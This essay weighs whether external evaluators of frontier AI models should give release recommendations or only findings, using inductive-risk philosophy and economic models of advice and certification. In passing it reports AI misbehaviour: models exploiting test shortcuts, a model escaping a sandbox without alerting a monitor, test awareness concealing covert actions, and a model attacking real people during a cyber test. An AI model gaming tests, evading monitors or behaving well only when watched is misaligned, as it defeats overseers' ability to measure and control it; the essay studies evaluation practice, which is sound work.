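# Should evaluators of frontier AI models recommend for or against release, or only report findings?

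## What do evaluators of frontier AI models report, and who decides on release?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them, and each company normally decides for itself when to release a model. Since 2023, outside organizations have tested many of these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for a tendency to deceive the people who run them. Some publish only what they measured. Others also judge how large the risk is, and a few have advised against a release. Whether evaluators should give such advice is an open question, because an evaluator who does so takes part in a decision that someone else makes and has to answer for.

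### The parties and the route to release

A model's developer is the company that builds it. An evaluator is a person or body outside the developer's product team that tests the model or reviews evidence about its risks. Many evaluators are private. The nonprofit METR, for example, has published reports on models from GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Apollo Research, another private evaluator, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer.

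Governments run testing bodies too, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Ten governments and blocs have linked their testing bodies through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to have "AI Safety Institutes" in its name. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) explains that the members have since turned to strengthening the science behind evaluations. A regulator, by contrast, is a public body that can order a company to act or penalise it. Whether a testing body has any such power depends on the country.

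In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, described the usual route to release. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators can contribute at both stages, but in the Forum's account they complement the company's own process rather than replace it. OpenAI likewise treats outside tests on early versions of its models as a supplement to its own.

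Evaluators have little time to test a model before launch. In 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* put quick automated testing at one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. It put the most thorough testing, which uses expert attackers and sometimes studies of human users, at several weeks. How thoroughly an evaluator can test a model therefore depends partly on how long before the planned launch the developer hands it over.

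In 2026, external evaluation became less closely tied to public launches. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model, shortly before launch, come too late for some of the worst risks, because companies use their models internally long before the public does. Its example comes from much earlier in development, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. "Release" therefore has to include release within the company. Developers have responded by admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access to staff, systems or internal data is close to an employee's. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR in October 2026, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower ones with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Some evaluations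 are not tied to a launch at all. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies, and METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically, regardless of what the companies are releasing.

### Five levels of output

An evaluation can stop at any of five levels: a raw result, an interpreted finding, a risk conclusion, a deployment recommendation or a binding decision. A hypothetical test shows what each level adds.

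Suppose a developer gives an evaluator three weeks with an unreleased model. The evaluator builds a simulated company network, instructs the model to break in and copy a customer database, and lets it try 50 times with its safeguards switched off. The scoring program counts 30 successes, and this 60 percent success rate is the **raw result**. Producing it requires a model, a test environment and a scoring rule.

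Then the evaluator reads the logs. In 9 of the 30 successes, the model had opened a password file that the evaluator's engineers left in the network by mistake. Counting those runs as failures leaves 21 successes in 50, or 42 percent, and with so few attempts the true rate could be from 29 to 56 percent. (Dropping the nine runs would give 21 in 41, or 51 percent.) The model was also still improving when its attempts hit their spending limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better. The developer's previous model succeeded in 10 percent of its attempts. All of this makes up a **finding**, an account of what the evaluator tested, how, what resulted, and how uncertain the result is. Producing one requires the logs, a baseline for comparison, and people who know how such tests go wrong.

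A score can badly mislead if it is published without its computing budget and its disqualified runs. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which estimated the length of task the model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. The same document cites a UK AISI cyber test in which a tenfold increase in the computing budget raised performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

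To draw a **risk conclusion** about harm from the 42 percent figure, however carefully measured, the evaluator has to know who would misuse the model, how closely real networks resemble the simulated one, what attackers can already do with other tools, and how well the safeguards hold. In the example, the evaluator spends a week attacking the safeguards and finds wording that usually gets past them. It concludes that release as planned would let moderately skilled criminals break into small companies they can't break into today, and that the evidence does not support the developer's claim of low added risk. UK AISI said in 2024 that this step is impossible without detailed modelling of how a capability leads to real harm. OpenAI similarly uses "evaluation" for a particular test and "assessment" for a broader judgment of whether the evidence supports a claim.

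Readers sometimes get an evaluator's conclusion without the findings behind it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Anyone who makes a **deployment recommendation** needs to know more than the risk. They also need some estimate of the benefits and alternatives, and a risk threshold, which is the level of risk above which the decision-maker would not release. The model in the example might help defenders find holes in their networks before criminals do, and a rival's model might already offer the same ability. The developer could also wait a month, or sell only to vetted security firms. Here the evaluator advises the developer to give security firms access now and to withhold the model from the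 public until the safeguards stop the known bypass. The developer may ignore this advice. Apollo Research gave real advice of this kind in 2025, on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

An evaluator can make recommendations without advising for or against release. Before OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b, which let anyone download and alter it, METR (2025) reviewed the company's experiments on how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by retraining it. METR made 17 recommendations about the testing and the information behind it, and OpenAI reported adopting 9. METR did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights. It asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as highly capable in a dangerous field. OpenAI answered that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, so an outsider who wanted to advise on the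 release would have had to set their own.

The **binding decision** comes last. In the example, the developer's chief executive reads the evaluator's report, the company's own tests, the sales forecast and the legal advice, then releases the model to all paying customers with a stricter filter. The executive may know more than the evaluator about the business, but this step mainly adds the authority to release the model or hold it back.

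### Producing facts and analysing evidence

The levels classify what evaluators deliver. In his 2026 notes on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris of the research organisation Redwood Research divides the work itself into two kinds. Some evaluators produce facts by running capability tests, attacking safeguards or trying to break into a company's systems. Others analyse evidence, much of it produced by the company, and work out what it supports. Shlegeris counts the dangerous-capability tests of METR and UK AISI as fact production, along with CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk is evidence analysis, and its *Frontier Risk Report* is both.

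Shlegeris suspects that in the most dangerous period, outsiders should produce only a small part of the relevant facts and the company should report the rest. Whoever judges the overall risk would then be several steps removed from the people running tests. He sees little use in having the same organisation both test a company's security and assess the overall risk, and finds it odd that well-known papers on AI auditing group the two activities together.

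Testing a model and reviewing a developer's whole safety argument do seem to require different skills. Testing takes engineers who can draw out a model's full abilities, and specialists in biology or computer security. For reviewers, the Frontier Model Forum also asks for specialist knowledge, along with experience of structured argument and the ability to spot unstated assumptions, selective use of data and circular reasoning. It is less clear whether the two tasks need separate organisations. Several of METR's most urgent points about gpt-oss concerned a single biology benchmark, an earlier version of which had overestimated performance, and a reviewer who had never built a test might well have missed them.

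Producing facts and reviewing a safety argument also require different access. To produce facts, UK AISI wants a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to retrain the model. A reviewer of the safety argument may never need to touch the model, but does need the company's risk analyses, thresholds and criteria for accepting a risk. Conversations with staff help too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint about OpenAI's embedded evaluators from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. More time with the model would not meet her objection, because she values employees for their ability to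 "tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo Research may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

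Shlegeris calls it "evidence-laundering" when a report's conclusions rest on facts it does not state. He does not mean this as an insult, since the practice lets the public learn something from material a company would never publish. But readers have to take the evaluator's word for the conclusions.

### Independence, capture and accountability

How far an evaluator's word can be trusted depends first on **independence**, its ability to choose its methods and state its results without interference from those with a stake in them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes partial independence. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on its requests for further access and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a financial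 test, under which evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it for money.

**Capture** happens when an evaluator or regulator comes to serve those it is meant to check. A reader of Shlegeris's notes offered the standard example, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which kept quiet about fraud at the energy company Enron because Enron was too big a client to lose. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Ties like these make capture easier too, but they do not show that METR has softened a result.

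**Accountability** means that an identifiable party must explain a decision and bear the consequences. If criminals used the model in the invented example to shut down a hospital, the developer would have to explain why it released the model, and could face lawsuits or fines. Anthropic gives accountability as a reason for inviting evaluators in, since it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them.

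### Where should an evaluator stop?

The question is at which of the five levels an evaluator should stop, and whether the answer differs for public and private bodies. Most of the dispute is about whether evaluators should go from a risk conclusion to a deployment recommendation. A findings-only mandate is a rule or practice under which an evaluator may publish risk conclusions but does not make deployment recommendations.

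UK AISI thought in 2024 that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe. A recommendation to release can look much like a certificate, so evaluators have reason to be cautious about making one. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

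Public and private evaluators might reasonably differ on whether to recommend for or against release or only report findings. A private evaluator usually gets access to an unreleased model from the developer, who can refuse it next time. A government body can draw on national security knowledge that private evaluators lack, and a company may find it hard to treat a government's advice as optional.

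## Can an evaluator report findings without making value judgments?

A findings-only mandate assumes that evaluators can supply facts while someone else decides which risks are worth taking. Philosophers of science have debated since the mid-twentieth century whether scientists can divide the work this way. The debate concerns inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. If the amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do, then even a plain statement of fact involves a value judgment, a judgment about what matters ethically or socially.

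### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its best-known form:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
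5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compared two hypotheses from industrial quality control: that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We would want much more confidence before accepting the first, because a mistake could kill people. Statisticians face the same choice when they pick a significance level. A researcher who tests at the 5 percent level accepts a one in twenty chance of finding an effect when there is none, and the data don't determine that level.

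Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, granted that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory finds no active polio virus in a sample from a batch of vaccine. A physician inoculating a child needs more confidence in the batch than a vet inoculating a pet monkey, so a single verdict of safe or unsafe will be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey argued that the scientist should instead give both of them the same probability that the batch is free of active virus and let each decide whether to use it.

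This seems to be the best philosophical case for a findings-only mandate, since the readers of a model evaluation also have different risk thresholds. But Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that anyone who reports that a hypothesis has probability *p* accepts another hypothesis, that the first has probability *p*. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept the second hypothesis either, though he considered the objection among the weightiest against his view. He also conceded that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that difficulties of this kind might be fatal to it.

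### Zero failures in 40 runs

An evaluator might run a model 40 times in a scenario where it could secretly switch off its own monitoring, and find that it never does. The evaluator could report the same result as "we found no evidence of the behaviour" or as "the 95 percent upper bound on the behaviour's rate is about 7 percent".

To get the bound, the evaluator asks how high the true rate could be before 40 clean runs became a surprise. If the model misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others, the chance of 40 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^40. The bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

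(1 − *p*)^40 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

If the model's true failure rate were above 7.2 percent, the 40-run test would have had more than a 95 percent chance of catching at least one failure. A model that misbehaves in 1 percent of runs has a 67 percent chance of completing 40 runs without a failure, but it would misbehave about 1,000 times a day if customers gave it 100,000 similar tasks a day. The evaluator would need about 300 runs without a failure to lower the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate to 1 percent.

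A busy reader may take "no evidence of the behaviour" to mean that the model doesn't do it. The upper bound may lead readers to ask whether 7 percent would be tolerable, and some will wrongly think the model misbehaves 7 percent of the time, when the observed rate was zero. An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by printing "0 of 40" beside the bound. Even then, the 95 percent confidence level is a convention. The bound is 5.6 percent at 90 percent confidence and 10.9 percent at 99 percent.

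None of these numbers is the probability that Jeffrey wanted scientists to report. To calculate that, the evaluator also needs to estimate how likely each possible rate was before the test, and 40 runs can't establish which starting estimate is right. An evaluator who starts out treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely will conclude, after 40 clean runs, that there is a 66 percent chance that the true rate exceeds 1 percent. If the evaluator instead starts with even odds that the model never misbehaves, and treats all rates as equally likely if it does, that chance falls below 2 percent.

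### Judgments buried in the data

Jeffrey's division of labour also assumes that scientists pass on all the information the user needs to make a decision. Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that they often can't, because they take inductive risks long before they have a result to report.

Her main case is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Pathologists classified the slides for the original study, again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and got different counts each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 had a new classification system that was meant to be clearer, but they still disagreed and had to vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer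 than it is, while one who calls them all malignant will count too many and make it look more dangerous. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

A regulator who receives only the final count can't revisit those borderline calls. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have fully solved the problem either, because the higher doses left liver damage visible on the slides, and most of the borderline growths were in the higher-dose groups. Douglas concludes that scientists have to weigh the consequences of each kind of error themselves. She gives values only an indirect role, in helping to decide which errors to risk, and never treats them as evidence that something is true. On her view, an evaluator may set a stricter scoring rule because missing a danger would be harmful, but may not score a model as safe just because a safe model would be welcome.

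The same study had a version of the 40-run problem. There were only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to show an effect if the lowest dose gave cancer to an extra 1 percent of rats. Even so, some scientists took the lack of a significant increase in tumours at that dose as a sign that small doses do no harm.

### Hedging the findings

Betz replied in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) that scientists don't have to choose one interpretation and defend it. They can repeat the analysis under each plausible model and significance level, then report the range of results. They can also make a finding conditional, as in "if we count borderline growths as malignant, the result is this". When the evidence is very poor, they can report only what is possible, or say that they don't know. Betz's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose guidance to authors distinguishes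 six states of knowledge, ranging from the best, where they may give a full probability distribution, to the worst, where they should simply report their ignorance.

Douglas had objected in a later book that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so somebody still has to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz thinks scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the claim that plutonium is toxic. Some doubt would remain, but only the kind that applies to every fact and that no decision-maker worries about.

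Betz seems right that an evaluator can remove many value judgments from a finding this way. The Dow slides would have caused less trouble if every reader had seen all three counts and the rules behind them. The harder problem is communication. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* attributes the unavoidable judgments to the form in which advisers must communicate their results. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" claims. The summary of a model evaluation has the same problem, because it has room for only a few of the results a full sensitivity analysis would produce.

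The British government's announcement of UK AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, shows how a summary's emphasis can affect how worrying the findings seem. It says the report "is not intended to make policy recommendations". It also says that the time testers needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, and refers to "huge strides". It adds that every system tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. A summary that began with this vulnerability, and then mentioned that testers could defeat a newer model in a few hours, would have been just as accurate and much more worrying.

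Betz admits that scientists may lack the resources to find every uncertainty and test how much it matters. He treats value-free advice as an ideal to approach. An evaluator with three weeks before a launch will often have to stop well short of it.

### Choices in a model test

The first choice is which risks to test. Rudner did not base his argument on such choices, because defenders of value-free science can reply that picking a topic comes before the science begins. That reply is less useful to an evaluator than to a university scientist, because if a report covers hacking and biological weapons but leaves out, say, manipulation of users, some readers will take the omission as reassurance. Listing the risks that nobody tested would be an easy remedy.

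Evaluators also have to decide how hard to try to draw out a capability. An evaluator who stops after a few simple prompts may miss an ability that a patient criminal would find, but one who spends months building special tools may credit the model with an ability that almost no real user could bring out. Scores often keep rising with more computing, as they did in UK AISI's cyber test, so the evaluator can't wait for them to level off. Where to stop depends on which attackers the evaluator has in mind and how bad it would be to underestimate them. Betz's remedy works well here if the evaluator has the resources to report the score at several budgets.

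An evaluator also has to decide what counts as a success and which attempts to count. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests of unreleased models for properties that make it possible to catch an AI system misbehaving. One test measured how often a model could break out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off did this in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out in the weakest sandbox. Earlier models had stayed below 15 percent. But the 45 percent excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, which were 64 percent of the total. Over all runs, its success rate was about 16 percent.

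Both figures are correct. The 45 percent figure is more useful to readers who worry that users could talk the model out of refusing, and the 16 percent figure to those who want to know how often this version would actually escape in such a test. Publishing the refusal rate lets readers work out either one.

The scoring tool can favour one kind of error too. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI built an automated detector of cheating and revised it several times to reduce false positives. It then tested the detector on known examples to estimate how many cases it missed, and told readers to treat the resulting figures as lower bounds. A developer that has to answer accusations of cheating would probably approve of the focus on false positives, while a buyer might have preferred a more sensitive detector. The buyer can at least learn from the disclosure that the figures are likely to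 be too low.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluators find it harder to qualify their results when a model may know it is being tested. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs. A model can consider this without believing it, and the figure alone doesn't show that the model behaved any differently. But a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do outside tests.

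Suppose the model in the invented 40-run test had such thoughts at the same rate, or in about 38 runs. If the evaluator discards those runs, two are left, and the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour rises from 7 percent to 78 percent. If the evaluator keeps them, the 7 percent bound holds only for a model that thinks somebody may be watching. More runs of the same kind would lower the bound, but it would still hold only for such a model.

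A third option is to measure the effect of the suspicion and adjust for it. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes experiments in which researchers altered the written reasoning of OpenAI models. Removing awareness of being tested from the reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and adding it lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. These results suggest that test awareness can hide a large share of bad behaviour, though there is little reason to expect the same ratio in another model or test.

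Developers don't always publish an estimate of this kind. The pseudonymous critic cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic reported signs that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. The company gave little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers have to guess how much to discount the audit.

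Evaluators also have to decide how to interpret bad behaviour by a model that thinks its surroundings are fake. During a UK AISI cyber test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

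Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Much of the case for this is factual, since the model's reasoning about what was real proved unreliable. But an evaluator who follows the advice will sometimes fault a model for something it would never do outside a simulation. Accepting that error to avoid excusing a dangerous model is a value judgment of the kind Rudner described, and probably a sensible one.

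### Separating assessment from management

US regulators of chemicals and food additives faced a similar problem. By the early 1980s, their decisions on saccharin, asbestos and many other substances had come into question, and Congress asked for a study of how to make the underlying science more reliable and objective. The result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which specialists call the Red Book. It distinguished risk assessment, the scientific work of estimating how much harm a hazard may do, from risk management, the policy choice of what to do about it.

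The committee did not conclude that the two activities needed separate organisations. Frank Press, the council's chairman, wrote in the letter accompanying the Red Book that the committee recommended "no radical changes in the organizational arrangements" for assessing risks. The basic problem, he wrote, was incomplete data, which reorganising the work would not fix. The committee members described their own judgments as "necessarily subjective". Ten years later, in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), committee member D. Warner North also recommended improving the process of assessment and leaving the institutions as they were.

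That reasoning applies fairly well to AI. If a developer hands its 40-run test to an outside evaluator, the evaluator still has only 40 runs and a model that may detect that it is being tested. Separation may still be worthwhile because an outsider may find it easier to resist pressure to soften the wording.

### What a findings-only mandate can exclude

A findings-only mandate can keep an evaluator from weighing a model's benefits against its risks, setting the threshold for release, or advising anyone to release the model. Deciding that a missed act of sabotage is worse than a false alarm is a much narrower judgment than deciding that a model's value to hospitals or software firms justifies the chance of sabotage. Evaluators can't avoid the first kind of judgment, but that doesn't justify their making the second.

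Evaluators judge which errors matter most when they choose the risks, the budget, the scoring rule and the wording. The mandate can't exclude these judgments, but it can require evaluators to disclose them. For example, it could require them to disclose the scoring rule before the first run, and afterwards to report the number of excluded runs and the results under at least one other reasonable rule. Douglas and Betz could probably both support that, even though they disagree about whether disclosure ever makes a finding value-free.

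Risk conclusions are difficult to report without making value judgments. An evaluator who writes that the evidence does not support a developer's safety claim has rejected a hypothesis in Rudner's sense, and must have used some standard for how much support is enough. The evaluator can state that standard, so that a reader with a stricter or looser one can reach a different conclusion. Even so, a mandate that allows risk conclusions also allows the kind of value judgment that Jeffrey wanted to leave to the user.

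## What does a release verdict tell a decision-maker that findings do not?

A findings-only mandate leaves the threshold for release to whoever makes the release decision. In the simplest version of that decision, releasing a model brings a benefit *B*, along with a probability *p* of severe harm that would cost *L*. The expected cost is *p* × *L*, so release is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* < *B*, or equivalently *p* < *B*/*L*.

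The risk threshold is therefore *B*/*L*. Suppose a developer and a government are considering the same model, and both value its benefit at $10 billion. The developer counts only its own losses and puts the cost of severe harm at $200 billion. The government also counts everyone else's losses and puts the cost at $1,000 billion. An evaluator estimates *p* at 3 percent.

| | Benefit *B* | Cost of harm *L* | Threshold *B*/*L* | Expected cost at *p* = 3% | Best choice |
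|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 | 200 | 5% | 6 | Release |
| Government | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 30 | Withhold |

Neither the developer nor the government has made a mistake, and both can use the estimate of 3 percent. An evaluator that recommends for or against release has to pick a threshold, and whichever one it picks, the advice will be wrong for one of the two parties.

A recommendation alone also doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose the evaluator adopts the government's threshold and publishes only its advice against release. The developer learns only that *p* is above 1 percent. If it previously thought every value from 0 to 10 percent was equally likely, its best estimate is now 5.5 percent, and it will withhold a model that it would have released if it had known the true figure.

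The uncertainty in the estimate also affects how much further testing is worth. Suppose the 3 percent is an average, and *p* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 5.5 percent. A further test that showed which would be worth 2.5 to the government, because half the time the government could release a model it would otherwise have blocked, for a net gain of 5. The same test would be worth only 0.5 to the developer. Neither could work out the test's value from a verdict of "do not release".

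The rule oversimplifies by assuming that withholding the model carries no risk, that the benefit comes even if the harm occurs, and that a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 is no worse than a certain loss of 10. If a rival already sells a model with the same ability, *p* should include only the risk that this release adds. The biggest problem is that no capability test measures *p*, so the example really supports publishing risk conclusions, not just test scores.

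### Decision-makers who can't use the findings

One argument for recommendations is that a minister or board member may have only an afternoon to read a long technical report, and may not know which of its caveats matter. The evaluator has spent weeks with the model and read the logs, so it seems wasteful not to ask whether the evaluator would recommend release.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) analysed how a busy superior relies on a better-informed subordinate. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their theory, both parties investigate possible projects. A superior who learns enough picks the project they like best. A superior who learns too little accepts the subordinate's proposal if their aims overlap enough, because choosing blindly could turn out worse.

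Suppose a board understands 25 percent of its release decisions and its evaluator understands 90 percent. Suppose also that they have an 80 percent chance of favouring the same option, and that when they differ, the evaluator's choice is worth nothing to the board. The evaluator then has real authority in 0.75 × 0.9 = 67.5 percent of cases. The board ends up with its own best option in 25 + (67.5 × 0.8) = 79 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent if it had no advice and did nothing whenever it was uninformed. In another 13.5 percent of cases, it follows the advice and approves something it would have rejected had it understood the issue.

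That is a large gain for the board, but an evaluator who is officially only an adviser now makes two thirds of the decisions, and the board still has to answer for them. Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency both increase a subordinate's real authority. The sooner a product will be obsolete, the more likely the superior is to approve a proposal after a quick look. Frontier models are probably an extreme case, because a developer may replace them within months.

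Their theory also suggests that advisers work harder when superiors seldom overrule them, which favours taking recommendations seriously. But it implies that advisers have a reason to withhold information too. An adviser gains from a better-informed superior only if the superior's choice is likely enough to suit the adviser. With the numbers above, the evaluator gets its way 90 percent of the time when the board is uninformed but only 80 percent when the board is informed, so the evaluator does better if the board stays dependent on it. If evaluators make recommendations, it would be sensible to require them to publish their findings as well.

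This theory describes a government minister or a company board better than it describes a developer's safety team. The team helped build the model and may well know more about it than an evaluator who had access for three weeks. Also, uninformed superiors in the theory do nothing unless someone proposes a project, whereas a company with a launch date may release the model unless someone objects.

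The argument from expertise has a more basic limit. An evaluator's knowledge of the model helps it estimate *p*, but doesn't help it judge how much a hospital would lose by waiting six months, or how a government should weigh that loss against a small chance of disaster. Even in estimating *p*, an expert in cyberattacks may have little to add about biological weapons.

The evaluator can also help a non-expert reader without giving a verdict. It could write, "On our estimate, release makes sense only if you would accept a 3 percent chance of severe harm." The reader then has to decide how much risk to accept, but doesn't need to understand testing. Many decision-makers have probably never set such a threshold, and a recommendation would supply one. Compared with a good risk conclusion, a verdict mainly adds that threshold, along with any hunches the evaluator couldn't justify in writing. The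 hunches may be valuable, but the evaluator could report them as hunches.

### Advice that nobody can check

Some evaluators want more caution than the developer does, and others may want to keep the developer's goodwill. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies how much an expert whose preferences differ from the listener's can communicate when the listener can't verify the advice.

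Suppose that risk runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and that a decision-maker wants to set restrictions at the same level as the risk. The evaluator knows the risk and wants restrictions 10 points stricter than the decision-maker does. If the decision-maker believed exact reports, the evaluator would add 10 to each one. The decision-maker would expect this, so exact reports can't remain credible.

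Crawford and Sobel showed that the expert will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Here there are at most two ranges, below 30 and above 30. The decision-maker responds to "low" with restrictions of 15 and to "high" with restrictions of 65, the midpoints of the ranges. At a risk of exactly 30, the evaluator wants restrictions of 40, which is 25 points from either response. It prefers the first response at lower risks and the second at higher risks, so it has nothing to gain by lying. (Lecture notes from Columbia University derive the boundaries for this type of problem.) The evaluator could credibly use three ranges if it wanted restrictions only 5 points stricter than the decision-maker does, but it could communicate nothing if it wanted them 25 or more points stricter.

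So when nobody can check an evaluator's claims and everyone knows it leans one way, a reader may learn no more from a detailed report than from the word "low" or "high". Outside readers are partly in this position when a developer redacts the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But the theory covers only a single exchange, and these readers can also consider METR's record. Reputation is an imperfect remedy because it can take a long time to tell honest error from manipulation, as Dranove and Jin point out in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010).

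Crawford and Sobel's theory is too pessimistic for most test results, because the developer can inspect the logs or run the test again. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts their approach with theories of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Test scores are closer to verifiable disclosure, while an overall judgment that a model is too dangerous is closer to what Crawford and Sobel describe. This favours detailed findings wherever somebody independent can check them, and gives readers a reason to discount a verdict that goes beyond the findings.

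### Why a certifier might publish only a pass

Evaluators could also choose to say less than they know. Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) showed that, under certain conditions, a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard.

For example, suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, with every value equally common. Sellers know what their own products are worth, but buyers don't, so buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. The only certifier charges 50 and certifies anything that isn't worthless. Buyers assume that uncertified products are worthless and pay 50, the average value, for certified ones. Sellers just break even after the fee, so the certifier collects the entire value of the market while telling buyers almost nothing. If it published each product's exact value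 instead, sellers of poor products wouldn't pay for certification. The most it could then earn is 12.5 per product on the market, by charging a fee of 25 that only the better half of sellers would pay.

Besides the monopoly, the result assumes that the certifier can commit to a disclosure rule and charges everyone the same fee, and that sellers know their own quality and can't change it. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, found that a certifier who can charge more for better certificates earns just as much by disclosing everything. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that certifiers need to reveal information when quality depends on the producer's effort. AI developers can improve their safeguards, and a bare pass gives them little reason to improve them beyond what passing requires.

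Lizzeri showed that competition can change the result completely, leading certifiers to reveal everything. A rival could offer the best sellers a certificate that shows how good they are, and once those sellers left, the basic certificate would be worth less. But Dranove and Jin call the overall effect of competition ambiguous, because sellers can also shop around for a favorable certifier. If a developer could commission five evaluations and publish only the most flattering, the public would get a biased picture even if all five evaluators were honest.

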